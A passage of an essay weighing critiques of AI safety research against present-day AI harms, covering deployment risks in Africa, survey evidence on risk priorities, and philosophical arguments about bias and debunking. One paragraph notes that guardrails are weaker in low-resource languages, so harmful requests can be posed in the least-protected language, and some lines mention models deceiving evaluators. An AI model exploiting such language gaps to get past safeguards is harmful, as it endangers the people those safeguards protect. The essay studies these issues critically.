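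The scores are rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and at first agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement improved after they read its explanations and changed some of their own scores. "Disengaged" is also a strong word for a paper on a technical fault whose authors had no reason to mention ethics.

Disengagement between the two fields does more damage where a remedy for one problem causes another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the finding that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalised groups. They call for systematic studies of how the fields' safeguards interact and who suffers when they conflict. Such studies would cover the filters that Silva and Oduro found nobody in safety was taking responsibility for.

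### Harms that depend on where people use a model

Liz Orembo, who works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa and helps to draft Kenya's AI policy, distinguishes model risks from deployment risks in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping with a cyberattack, while deployment risks arise when an institution uses the system in a particular society. Her examples of deployment risks include a credit-scoring system that shuts informal workers out of finance, a digital identity scheme that citizens can't meaningfully refuse, and an automated welfare system with no means of appeal.

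A model can pass every laboratory test and still do harm of this kind. Orembo points out that many safety rules assume working courts, data protection authorities with real power, a reliable electricity supply and a press strong enough to expose failures. Suppose a company publishes a report admitting that its credit model performs badly for people without payslips. Publishing it may change nothing in a country where journalists, regulators and lawyers can't use the report to press the company to fix the problem, and far more of the population there may have no payslips.

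Orembo accepts that the dangers of advanced models are legitimate concerns, but she objects that international efforts measure those risks and overlook the African harms. She calls the African harms existential because of their "slow violence". This use of "existential" is much broader than is usual in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on the label.

The division between models and deployment is less sharp in one of her own examples, a medical translation system that fails in a language nobody tested it on. A laboratory could measure that failure without travelling to Africa. The blog post *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* quotes the journalist Rina Chandran's examples from Tigrinya, which about 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. It also told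 patients they had received intravenous insecticides instead of antibiotics.

According to Digital Trends' summary of *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (Chandran, 2026), an article for the news site Rest of World, models invent facts more often in languages with little training data, and guardrails that reliably catch harmful requests in English may work less well or be easier to evade in other languages. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) cites a Stanford paper finding that many popular models often fail in languages other than English. Tech Policy Press' *When AI can't understand your language democracy breaks down* describes a World Bank report on inconsistent and sometimes dangerous AI answers about health, agriculture and education.

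These failures are better evidence for the critics than the missing names in abstracts, because they affect identifiable people who use the same products as everyone else. They also matter to anyone worried about catastrophe, because a person who wants help with a weapon can ask in whichever language the safeguards handle worst. A company that tests mainly in English therefore leaves a gap that a terrorist could exploit and that could also harm a patient. Closing that gap would serve both fields, so the lack of testing is harder to excuse as a sensible division of labour.

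### Does concern about extinction take attention from present harms?

The evidence so far suggests that safety researchers neglect some harms. Critics often go further and claim that concern about extinction draws attention away from other harms. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI already poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asked in reply why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk.

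People have to choose between two concerns only if both need the same scarce resource. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the critics' argument that talk about existential risk distracts from present harms into three steps. Something must have changed, such as increased investment in AI, talk about existential risk must have caused that change, and the change must have drawn effort away from present harms. The article questions each step and suggests that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear.

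Attention is the easiest scarce resource to measure. The open letters of spring 2023 gave extinction risk a burst of publicity, so if it distracted people from other harms, the effect should have been visible soon afterwards. An analysis from later that year found the opposite for most topics. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were more common after the burst than in the months before, and several well-known critics of AI gained Twitter followers faster. Searches for copyright also rose, though a statistical model gave some evidence that interest in extinction had held them back. These comparisons are weak evidence, because interest in AI was growing generally and nobody knows how many people would have searched for algorithmic bias without the letters.

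*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

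The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risks. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First measurement | Repeat in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
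| Impact (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 supports the idea of distraction. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would appear significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the fall just missed significance (P = 0.051). They found no fall in Study 3, which was larger. Its reported figures imply the true change was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely. Of the six changes in the table, only the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 remained clearly significant after correction, and a rise is the opposite of what distraction would cause.

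These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers care less about present harms. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

That is too strong, because a participant rating two harms can give both a nine, whereas an editor with one front page has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to institutions' agendas and funding.

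Warnings about extinction may also attract less public attention than other concerns about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people before the incidents of summer 2026 put extinction on the evening news, so the public may respond differently now.

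### Money, talent and political time

Foundations that support work on AI's present harms kept funding it after the risk of extinction from AI became widely known. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, which raised the annual amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford also increased its support for Gebru's institute, from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but gave no timetable.

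These figures end in 2023, and spending on AI safety has grown enormously since then. That growth doesn't show that other work lost funding, which depends on what the donors would otherwise have paid for. A dollar that Moskovitz and Tuna spend on AI safety might well have gone to global health, another of their causes, but it is less likely that it would have gone to auditing hiring software. Direct competition is more plausible for public research money, since a government with a fixed budget for AI research has to divide it between the two fields.

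Researchers' time is also limited, and a doctoral student who spends five years on interpretability can't spend them on discrimination. But Silva and Oduro found that the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, while the total number of papers at the conferences nearly tripled. If safety were drawing researchers away from ethics, one would expect ethics research to have shrunk or grown more slowly than the conferences as a whole.

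At the machine learning and language-processing conferences, however, the ethics share fell to 4.2% in 2025. Silva and Oduro's totals imply that it was about 3% in 2020–22 and about 5% in 2023–24, so the fall is recent and the share is still higher than in 2020–22. Safety may have begun to attract people who would have studied ethics. Some researchers may also be studying the same subject under a new name; they might now describe work on measuring toxic language as red-teaming. One year's figures can't distinguish these explanations. But 88% of the papers in 2025 belonged to neither field, so a university that wanted more research on discrimination could find staff in many areas other than safety.

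Crowding out seems most likely with political time, because a legislature can pass only so many bills and a summit has only so many sessions. At the British summit on AI safety in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. This defence is reasonable if those bodies act, but it doesn't help people whose governments are unable to deal with the harms.

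By contrast, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of advanced models. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) In Britain, the House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article argues that focusing on immediate harms would not be enough either, because neither side adequately describes what AI may do in the Global South.

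An agenda can exclude a subject without anyone arguing against it. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers devoted the safety session to making national frameworks compatible, Orembo reports. Scientists used it to warn that advanced models can deceive people, and other delegates called for common standards. South Africa's delegate asked for frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries, but the session was about aligning existing rules, and participants did not discuss which harms those rules should cover.

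## Do people of other backgrounds rank the risks of AI differently?

South Africa's delegate in Geneva asked for frameworks suited to developing countries, and critics expect that a more varied group of researchers would likewise ask for different research. That expectation assumes that people's backgrounds affect how they rank the risks of AI. If a nurse in Lagos and an engineer in San Francisco would put the same dangers first once they knew the same facts, letting the nurse help choose the priorities might be fairer but would change them little.

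### Priorities among effective altruists

Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey of effective altruists has the most detailed figures from inside the community. About 1,850 people rated how much of the movement's resources each cause should get, from nothing to top priority. AI risk tied for first place with global health and poverty, though more respondents made AI a top priority (35%) than global health (30%). In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss (2025) then estimated how well these ratings were predicted by age, gender, year of joining, being white, being a student, and self-reported engagement with the movement.

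Engagement with effective altruism was the strongest predictor of which causes respondents prioritized. When dividing up the movement's resources, highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term causes that help people, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%, respectively. Men gave slightly more to longtermist causes than other respondents did, and being white made no substantial difference. Women and non-binary respondents prioritized climate change and mental health more than men did. Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, also lists global poverty but calls the effects small compared with that of engagement.

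Respondents' beliefs also predicted their priorities. People who rated AI risk highly tended to agree that effects on the very long-term future matter most, to accept a low probability of success if the payoff would be large, and to reject deferring to mainstream experts. This supports the suspicion that shared moral views shape the agenda more than gender or race does, although some people may have adopted those views after joining.

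Demographics mattered more in the 2022 survey, in which men, white respondents and younger respondents were more likely to favour longtermist causes over near-term ones. Rethink Priorities measured that preference differently that year, so it is unclear whether race now has less influence or the newer questions are worse at detecting it.

Comparing engagement with demographics is also difficult because people's priorities partly determine their engagement. Someone who cares mainly about climate change may find little to do in a movement that talks about AI, and drift away. A model that holds engagement constant could also hide an effect of gender. If women were less likely than men to return after a first meeting, and people who returned gradually came to worry about AI, gender would influence priorities through engagement.

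The survey can't show whether people's views depend on where they live. At first, living outside the United States seemed to predict different views on AI risk, climate change and mental health. Pedersen and Moss found that a few countries with unusual answers, such as India and the Philippines, were probably responsible, and that Americans answered much like people in most other countries, so they dropped country from the analysis. This made statistical sense, but critics say the field neglects places like India and the Philippines. Only about 70 of the people surveyed lived in Brazil, China, India or the Philippines, too few to tell whether their priorities really differ.

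### Alignment researchers and applicants

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* compares men and women in the 2024 survey of alignment researchers described earlier. Women were slightly less likely to see alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. They were also slightly less likely to think researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics or a similar subject, and more likely to want a more multidisciplinary field. But only about a dozen women took part, so one or two different answers could have produced a slight difference. More than 55% of the whole sample wanted a more multidisciplinary field, so many of the men did too.

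MATS has data on a larger group, 719 applicants to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes who gave their gender. Men leaned most strongly towards mechanistic interpretability, and women towards AI governance. Women were also more interested than men in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can work together. MATS suggested that differences in training might explain much of this gap in interests. Men make up about 80% of people in software engineering and physics, while women make up about 60% of people in the humanities.

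If MATS is right, recruiting more women from computer science would help governance research only a little, and recruiting more historians and lawyers of either sex would help it more. The applicants' choices suggest that men and women prefer different ways of making AI safe, but all of the applicants had already decided that AI safety was worth working on.

### What self-selection hides

Surveys of a community's members can miss even a large effect of background. Suppose groups A and B each contain 10,000 people, and 10% of group A but only 2% of group B rank extinction first among the risks of AI. If all of those people join the field and nobody else does, it will have 1,000 members from A and 200 from B. All of them will rank extinction first when surveyed, so someone reading the results may conclude that background makes no difference, even though that view is five times as common in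 group A as in group B.

Diversity figures can mislead in the same way. If group B had 50,000 people instead of 10,000, it would supply 1,000 members, as many as group A. The field would then be evenly split between the two groups, but its priorities would be the same as before.

Real communities select less strictly than this. About 30% of effective altruists did not rate AI as a top or near-top priority. Suppose that, in the two groups of 10,000, half the people who put extinction first join the field, along with 1% of everyone else. Then 85% of members from A and 51% of members from B would put extinction first, and the difference would show up easily in a survey. If a survey shows hardly any difference, that is some evidence that background matters little, as long as doubters in both groups are equally likely to join.

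Doubters in the two groups may not be equally likely to join. In this example, the difference between members from A and B would vanish if 90 of A's 9,000 doubters joined but only 18 of B's 9,800. A man who doubts that AI will cause extinction might stay because his university friends are members, while a woman with the same doubts might have no friends there and leave. In its 2020 survey, Rethink Priorities found no gender difference in support for longtermist causes among the more engaged respondents, although women and non-binary people gave more support to near-term causes at every level of engagement. Selection could explain the agreement among engaged members, but people of every gender could also be changing their minds as they become more involved.

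Which cause ranks first can also depend on who is surveyed. AE Studio surveyed about 250 effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause, excluding technical alignment researchers. These respondents considered global health and animal welfare more promising than AI risk, although they expected the rest of the movement to prefer AI. In Rethink Priorities' broader survey of the same year, AI tied for first.

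Lecture audiences are also self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll taken at a public lecture at Harvard. Before the lecture, the median estimate of existential risk from AI among 89 people was between 40% and 60%. The 25 who worked or studied at a university did not differ significantly from the other 64 on any measure. But people who are unworried about AI seldom attend lectures on its existential risk, so this result is poor evidence about academics and non-academics in general.

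### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the AI safety community in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveying 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks. The risks included discrimination, loss of privacy, AI-enabled weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the other answers and the reasons for them, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

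Each expert chose up to three risks that worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Even the most common choice received only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if the experts had spread their choices evenly. The experts disagree about what matters most, and their backgrounds could be one reason.

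Saeri and colleagues report the ratings for the panel as a whole and do not compare men with women or one region with another. About 68% of the experts were men. Among the 211 who gave a region, 79% chose North America or Europe, three people chose Latin America and the Caribbean, and two chose Africa, too few to represent the views of African experts. The panel's 184 men and 71 women could be compared, but only a large difference could be detected reliably. For a risk chosen as often as weapons and cyberattacks, a gap of less than about 12 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

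The Delphi method may also reduce the differences that critics are looking for. Experts who read one another's reasons can correct misunderstandings and move towards agreement, which helps a government that wants a single ranking. The first-round answers are better for studying the effect of background, because the experts had not yet seen anyone else's.

Rankings also depend on the question. The experts chose their top concerns and also rated the severity of risks, but only for risks they knew well. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth for severity. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks scored highest for severity, at 3.49 out of 5 each. The top rating, "catastrophic", included anything that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so a high severity rating does not mean that an expert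 feared extinction.

The panel judged the public and the users of AI to be the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks. But its members needed at least two years' relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts. Both kinds of selection make the panel a weak guide to the priorities of the people it judged most vulnerable.

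### What members of the public worry about

American women are more negative than men about how AI will affect the country over the next 20 years, according to Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026). Pew had earlier asked AI experts and the general public whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI.

| Group and feeling | Men | Women |
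|---|---|---|
| AI experts, more excited | 53% | 30% |
| AI experts, more concerned | 11% | 24% |
| US public, more excited | 15% | 7% |
| US public, more concerned | 46% | 55% |

The gap in excitement about AI between men and women was 23 points among experts and 8 points among the public. People can know a lot about AI and still feel very differently about it. Job type may explain some of the gap among experts, for instance if the men more often build AI systems and the women more often study their effects. Experts and the public differed more than men and women did. Men in the general public were 35 points more likely than male experts to be mainly concerned, and for women the gap was 31 points. Some of this must be self-selection, since people who dislike AI are less likely to make a career of it.

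Beatrice Magistro, R. Michael Alvarez and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada to try to explain the gender gap in views of AI's risks (Caltech, *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk*). Women were more likely than men to prefer a guaranteed $1,000 to a 50% chance of $2,000. They were also about 11% more likely to say that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, according to Newswav's *Women are more sceptical of AI than men*.

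The participants then read about a company adopting generative AI, and different groups were given different odds that its workforce would benefit. As the odds got worse, women's support fell faster than men's, according to PsyPost's *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*. When the benefit was certain, the gap disappeared. Magistro and colleagues concluded that women are more averse to risk and more exposed to AI's effects, judging exposure by education and occupation. Some of the apparent gender effect may therefore come from the jobs people do.

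It is hard to say how greater risk aversion would change the field's priorities. A cautious person might want to slow AI down until its makers can show it is safe, but might also prefer giving to a health charity with proven results over funding research with a small chance of preventing a catastrophe. Among effective altruists, those comfortable with low-probability, high-impact projects rated AI risk higher, so a more cautious membership might fear AI more yet spend less on AI safety.

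General concern about AI also doesn't show which risk worries people most. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) classifies respondents by British social grade and breaks their worries down further.

| Risk from AI | People who named it | Women among them |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of creativity | 1,496 | 57.5% |
| Terrorism | 965 | 55.5% |
| Job losses | 1,864 | 54.0% |
| Loss of human agency | 1,400 | 50.5% |
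| Disinformation | 1,402 | 50.4% |
| Bias | 676 | 45.8% |

Of the risks in the table, bias had the lowest proportion of women among the people who named it, and terrorism had one of the highest. One would expect more women in the bias group if people mainly feared the harms most likely to affect them. The figures also count against the idea that men worry about catastrophes while women worry about discrimination. Familiarity with the technology might explain the pattern, because biased algorithms are a fairly technical subject and women were only 43% of the people who said they could explain AI in detail. Terrorism is a poor substitute for extinction, though, so these figures can't show whether men or women would put extinction first.

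The evidence on race is less clear than the evidence on gender. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes, calls race an inconsistent predictor of how people respond to AI. Opinions are also changing quickly. Among Americans under 30, the share who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*. That rise is more than twice the gap between men and women in the general public, so a few years of experience with AI may affect people's views more than gender does.

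### The white male effect

Research on other hazards suggests how race and gender might together affect people's ratings of AI risk. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported that white men in the United States rated a long list of environmental and health hazards as less risky than white women and people of colour did. This became known as the white male effect. Most of it came from about 30% of the white men, who rated the risks from nearly all the hazards as very small. These men were better educated, richer and more conservative than the other respondents, and trusted institutions more.

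One explanation is that white men feel safer because they have more control over risky technologies and gain more from them. Dan Kahan and colleagues later proposed that people play down a danger when taking it seriously would threaten a way of life that gives them status. For example, a man who is proud of building an industry may be reluctant to believe that it poisons people.

The effect can't explain why AI safety researchers fear extinction. If white men tend to underrate hazards, a mostly white and male community should be too relaxed about AI, but these researchers are among the most alarmed people in the world. The effect better fits Andreessen and Sacks, who want AI development to go faster. Very few AI safety researchers are conservative, unlike the men who accounted for most of the original effect.

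In some surveys of the public, women have been more supportive than men of pausing and regulating AI. This is a difficulty for critics who suspect that the danger of extinction is exaggerated, because a field with more women might be more worried about AI in general, though not necessarily about extinction.

Critics could also argue that the white male effect makes present harms look small to white men. But a group can rate every hazard lower without ranking any of them differently. Suppose one group rates discrimination 8 out of 10 and extinction 6, while another rates them 6 and 4. Both groups put discrimination first. The order would change only if the gap between the groups were much larger for discrimination than for extinction, as it would be if the second group's ratings were 3 and 5. This could happen if people play down the harms they are least likely to suffer, but to show it, a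 study would have to compare several risks of AI rather than measure only concern about AI as a whole.

### Do governments speak for their publics?

In September 2026, The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* contrasted Western anxiety about AI with the hopes of the BRICS group, eleven countries including Brazil, India, China and South Africa. Coxon had just warned of a one in ten chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower progress. The BRICS leaders, meeting in New Delhi, declared that AI offers "immense opportunity" for growth and development. Xi Jinping, China's president, promised to help create a BRICS community for open-source AI and to help other members build smart factories.

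This contrast doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the speakers' countries and how much from their jobs. The Western statements come from a former employee and the chief executive of one AI company, while the others come from heads of government. An AI researcher in Delhi might agree with Coxon, and a Western trade minister might agree with the declaration.

Governments also have reasons to welcome AI. Amodei wanted the US government to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, and said any global slowdown should protect the lead of the United States and its allies. A government outside that alliance could take the risk of extinction seriously and still suspect such a slowdown would keep its country behind. It could also accept the same estimate of the danger and still think the risk worth taking, because a country with few doctors has more to gain from medical AI than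 a country with many.

The BRICS leaders also addressed the dangers of AI in their declaration, which called for safety, reliability and the mitigation of potential risks. Cyril Ramaphosa, South Africa's president, supported Amodei's call for external checks on AI companies and said that people should "neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly".

These leaders don't all represent their publics equally well, since voters can remove the governments of Brazil, India and South Africa but not China's. Even an elected government's signature is weak evidence of what its citizens fear, because few people base their vote on AI and diplomats write declarations that all the members can accept. A garment worker who expects a machine to take her job might not share her government's enthusiasm for smart factories. Comparing her views with those of a worker in Ohio or Dublin requires asking both the same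 question.

### A study that would isolate the effect of background

Researchers can't randomly assign people a gender or a country, but they could control for much of what usually varies with them. A study would need to recruit people before they join the field. It could randomly sample adults in several countries, such as Kenya, India and the United States, along with computing students from the same countries. The students would have similar training, so any differences in how they rank the risks would be harder to attribute to their degrees.

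Participants would divide a fixed budget among perhaps a dozen risks, with extinction listed separately from job losses, discrimination and weapons. Unlike separate ratings, a budget forces people to take money from one risk to spend more on another. Participants would also say how likely and how bad they think each outcome is. Two people may spend differently because they disagree about the facts, or because one of them cares more about future generations.

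Half of the participants, chosen at random, would read a briefing written jointly by critics and defenders of AI safety, then make their choices. The other half would choose, read the briefing, and choose again. If people of different backgrounds disagreed without the briefing but agreed after reading it, unequal information would explain most of the difference. If they still disagreed, the researcher could check whether moral views, occupation or personal experience of a harm explained the remaining difference.

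The samples would have to be fairly large. If 10% of one group and 5% of another put extinction first, the study would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is many more than the two Africans on the Delphi panel or the dozen women in the AE Studio survey, but an ordinary polling company could easily survey that many. The researcher could then contact the students again a few years later to see who had gone into AI safety. Comparing those students' original priorities with everyone else's would measure self-selection directly.

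Even a clear difference between individuals might not change what a committee decides, because a new member may stay quiet or be outvoted. A second experiment could test this by randomly assigning participants to small committees, some with members from similar backgrounds and others mixed, and giving each committee the same grant proposals and budget. If the mixed committees funded much the same projects as the others, adding people from new backgrounds to a real grants committee would probably not change its grants much.

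## When does a community's make-up count against its conclusions?

If mixed committees in the experiment funded different projects from uniform ones, as critics expect, that would show that background affects funding choices, but not which committees chose better. To show that the field's agenda is mistaken, critics would also have to explain how who holds a belief bears on whether it deserves trust.

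The crudest way to count a community's make-up against its conclusions is to commit the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake that seized its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemical ideas, but other chemists could test this one. Philosophers therefore separate the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which people examine the reasons for it. Jong and Visala observe in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered* that arguments against religion based on the causes of religious belief seem at first sight to confuse the two.

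*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) mentions the suggestion that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had an agonising skin disease. Even if that is true, a reader who wants to reject Marx's claims has to find fault with the reasons he gave for them. Likewise, longtermism's alleged descent from eugenics can't refute it.

The source of a claim matters when people accept it on someone's word. Suppose a doctor recommends a drug, and the patient then learns that the manufacturer pays the doctor for every prescription. The trial results haven't changed, and the drug may be excellent, but the patient was relying on the recommendation, which the doctor might have made regardless of the drug's quality. Most people are in the patient's position with AI. They can't assess a paper on how a neural network works internally, but they hear that many researchers are worried and take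 that as a reason to worry too.

### Biased by what standard?

Critics often call the AI safety community biased. In *Bias*, Kelly (2022) describes objectionable bias as a systematic departure from an objective norm or standard of correctness. Kishore (2024), in a review of the book, gives the example of an Uber driver who finds a pretext to cancel every booking from a black woman. He systematically breaks the norm against discrimination. A referee who makes random mistakes also breaks the rules of the game, but is incompetent rather than biased.

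On this account, anyone who alleges bias has to name the norm it violates. One norm for researchers is to believe things only as strongly as the evidence warrants. A researcher would violate this norm by accepting a shaky experiment because it made AI look dangerous, while rejecting an equally shaky one that made AI look safe. An outsider could test for this by sending reviewers two versions of the same paper with opposite results.

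A donor who claims to care about everyone equally is biased if he would pay more to prevent a death in San Francisco than one in Nairobi, even if all his factual beliefs are accurate. Companies that test their safeguards mainly in English may well be showing this kind of bias, but that isn't evidence that anyone has overestimated the danger of extinction.

Kelly thinks many biases are failures to treat like cases alike, but the cases have to be alike in a relevant way. A judge who convicts only when the evidence is overwhelming treats defendants differently but isn't biased. Likewise, a foundation that spends more on AI than on asteroids is biased only if the two deserve equal spending, which is part of what critics and defenders disagree about.

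Kelly also points out that our views on a subject affect whom we consider biased about it. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a thousand will think safety researchers nearly all err in the same direction, and someone who puts it at one in five will think the same of the critics. Both can make the accusation in good faith, but neither has given the other a reason to accept it. The paired papers would be better evidence because we can interpret the result without knowing how dangerous AI is.

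A reviewer of *Bias* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that some systematic errors are not biases. A referee who always misjudges the same kind of collision, whichever team it hurts, has misunderstood the rules but favours nobody. AI forecasters could be wrong in this way if they expected every new technology to arrive sooner than it does. Their forecasts would be just as inaccurate as biased ones, but critics would need separate evidence to show that the error came from the forecasters favouring people like themselves.

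### If everyone is partial

Many critics of science hold that nobody investigates anything from a neutral position. The philosopher Louise Antony called the difficulty this creates for them the bias paradox. If all inquiry is partial, critics can't object to male scientists' work on the grounds that it is partial, because the critics' own work is partial too. Similarly, a critic who says that AI safety reflects the concerns of engineers in California, and that all knowledge reflects somebody's concerns, has not identified a fault in the field.

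Antony's solution was to ask which kinds of partiality lead people towards the truth, instead of treating partiality itself as the fault. Suppose a child hears the word "rabbit" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean the animal, its ears or its running, but the child assumes it means the whole animal. The evidence doesn't require this, yet a child with no such assumptions would struggle to learn to talk. In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) argues against using "bias" in a sense that implies no criticism. The paradox remains whichever word people use, because the child's assumption still goes beyond the evidence.

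Researchers who study whether AI could cause human extinction have to go beyond the evidence, because no AI has ever done so. A safety researcher who suspects that a well-behaved model is hiding something will run tests that a more trusting colleague would skip. That suspicion may help the researcher catch real deception early, or lead them to read a plan into a garbled answer. A critic who always asks who profits will quickly spot a warning made for marketing, but may also mistake a sincere warning for marketing.

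People can test whether such a habit helps by counting how often it leads to right and wrong conclusions, over many more cases than GPT-2 and Hugging Face. Standpoint theorists, who think marginalised people have an advantage on some questions, would also have to show that the advantage extends to predicting what AI systems will do.

### Debunking the fear of extinction

*You just believe that because* (White, 2010) gives the example of White's belief that his friend Tom's baby is a boy. He believes it because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, and that memory both explains his belief and supports it. By contrast, "You fear extinction because you are privileged" offers an explanation for the fear that does not support it.

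A debunking argument tries to turn such an explanation into a reason for doubt. In the form that Kahane sets out, the charge against AI safety researchers has two premises and a conclusion:

1. *Causal premise:* Privilege explains why these researchers believe that AI may cause extinction.
2. *Epistemic premise:* Privilege is "off track", meaning that its influence on the belief has no connection with whether the belief is true.
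3. *Conclusion:* The researchers' belief is unjustified.

Even if both premises are true, AI may still cause extinction. Kahane stresses that debunking can take away a person's justification for a belief but can't show that the belief is false. Someone who decides by tossing a coin that it will rain has no good reason to expect rain, but it may still rain.

The epistemic premise is fairly easy to accept, since a man's salary has no bearing on whether people will lose control of an AI system. The argument therefore depends mostly on the causal premise, which is harder to meet because an influence unrelated to the truth debunks a belief only if it leaves no role for influences that do track the truth. Kahane remarks that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity. His limited musical talent helps explain his belief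 but doesn't undermine it, because his scientific reasoning also explains it.

Critics would therefore have to show that people would have been convinced whatever the evidence, not just that comfortable people have time to think about extinction. A student who reads about AI because he has a free evening, but changes his mind because of the experiments he reads about, resembles Einstein. Some cases fall in between, such as someone who joins the community for its company and looks for reasons later. Kahane distinguishes a person who finds good reasons this way, and goes on believing because of them, from one whose wish to believe also decides which reasons seem good.

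The evidence that privilege has this much power is weak. Wealthy men in Silicon Valley disagree about the danger, and so do eminent scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun dismisses the idea.

Selection is a more plausible explanation for the community's agreement. Kahane reports that the philosopher Tim Mulgan made a similar point about his own profession. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any pleasant experience, and most philosophers think our reluctance to plug in refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates are not convinced, but few of them become philosophers, so the agreement among professionals is less impressive than it looks. Likewise, a student who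 is unconvinced by the argument that AI could cause human extinction is unlikely to apply for an AI safety fellowship.

Selection explains why the members agree, not why each of them holds the belief. If Mulgan is right, a philosopher can no longer cite the consensus about the machine as evidence, but the reasons that first convinced her are as good as they ever were. The same is true of a safety researcher.

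### When a researcher should have doubts

Researchers may also wonder whether their own histories count against their conclusions. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements true because of what their words mean and statements true because of how the world is, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, because having gone to Oxford was no reason to think the distinction sound.

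Irrelevant factors influence everyone's beliefs, so they can't all be grounds for doubt. To identify the ones that are, Vavova imagines an experiment in which people watch a short video and then read data about whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. The experimenters later reveal that half the videos contained hidden cues that primed viewers to find the data convincing. A participant who found the data overwhelming can't conclude that she wasn't primed, because a primed participant would find them overwhelming too. She now knows there is a 50% chance that hidden cues distorted her judgement. The experimenter has learned nothing like this about himself, so he can keep trusting his own reading of the data.

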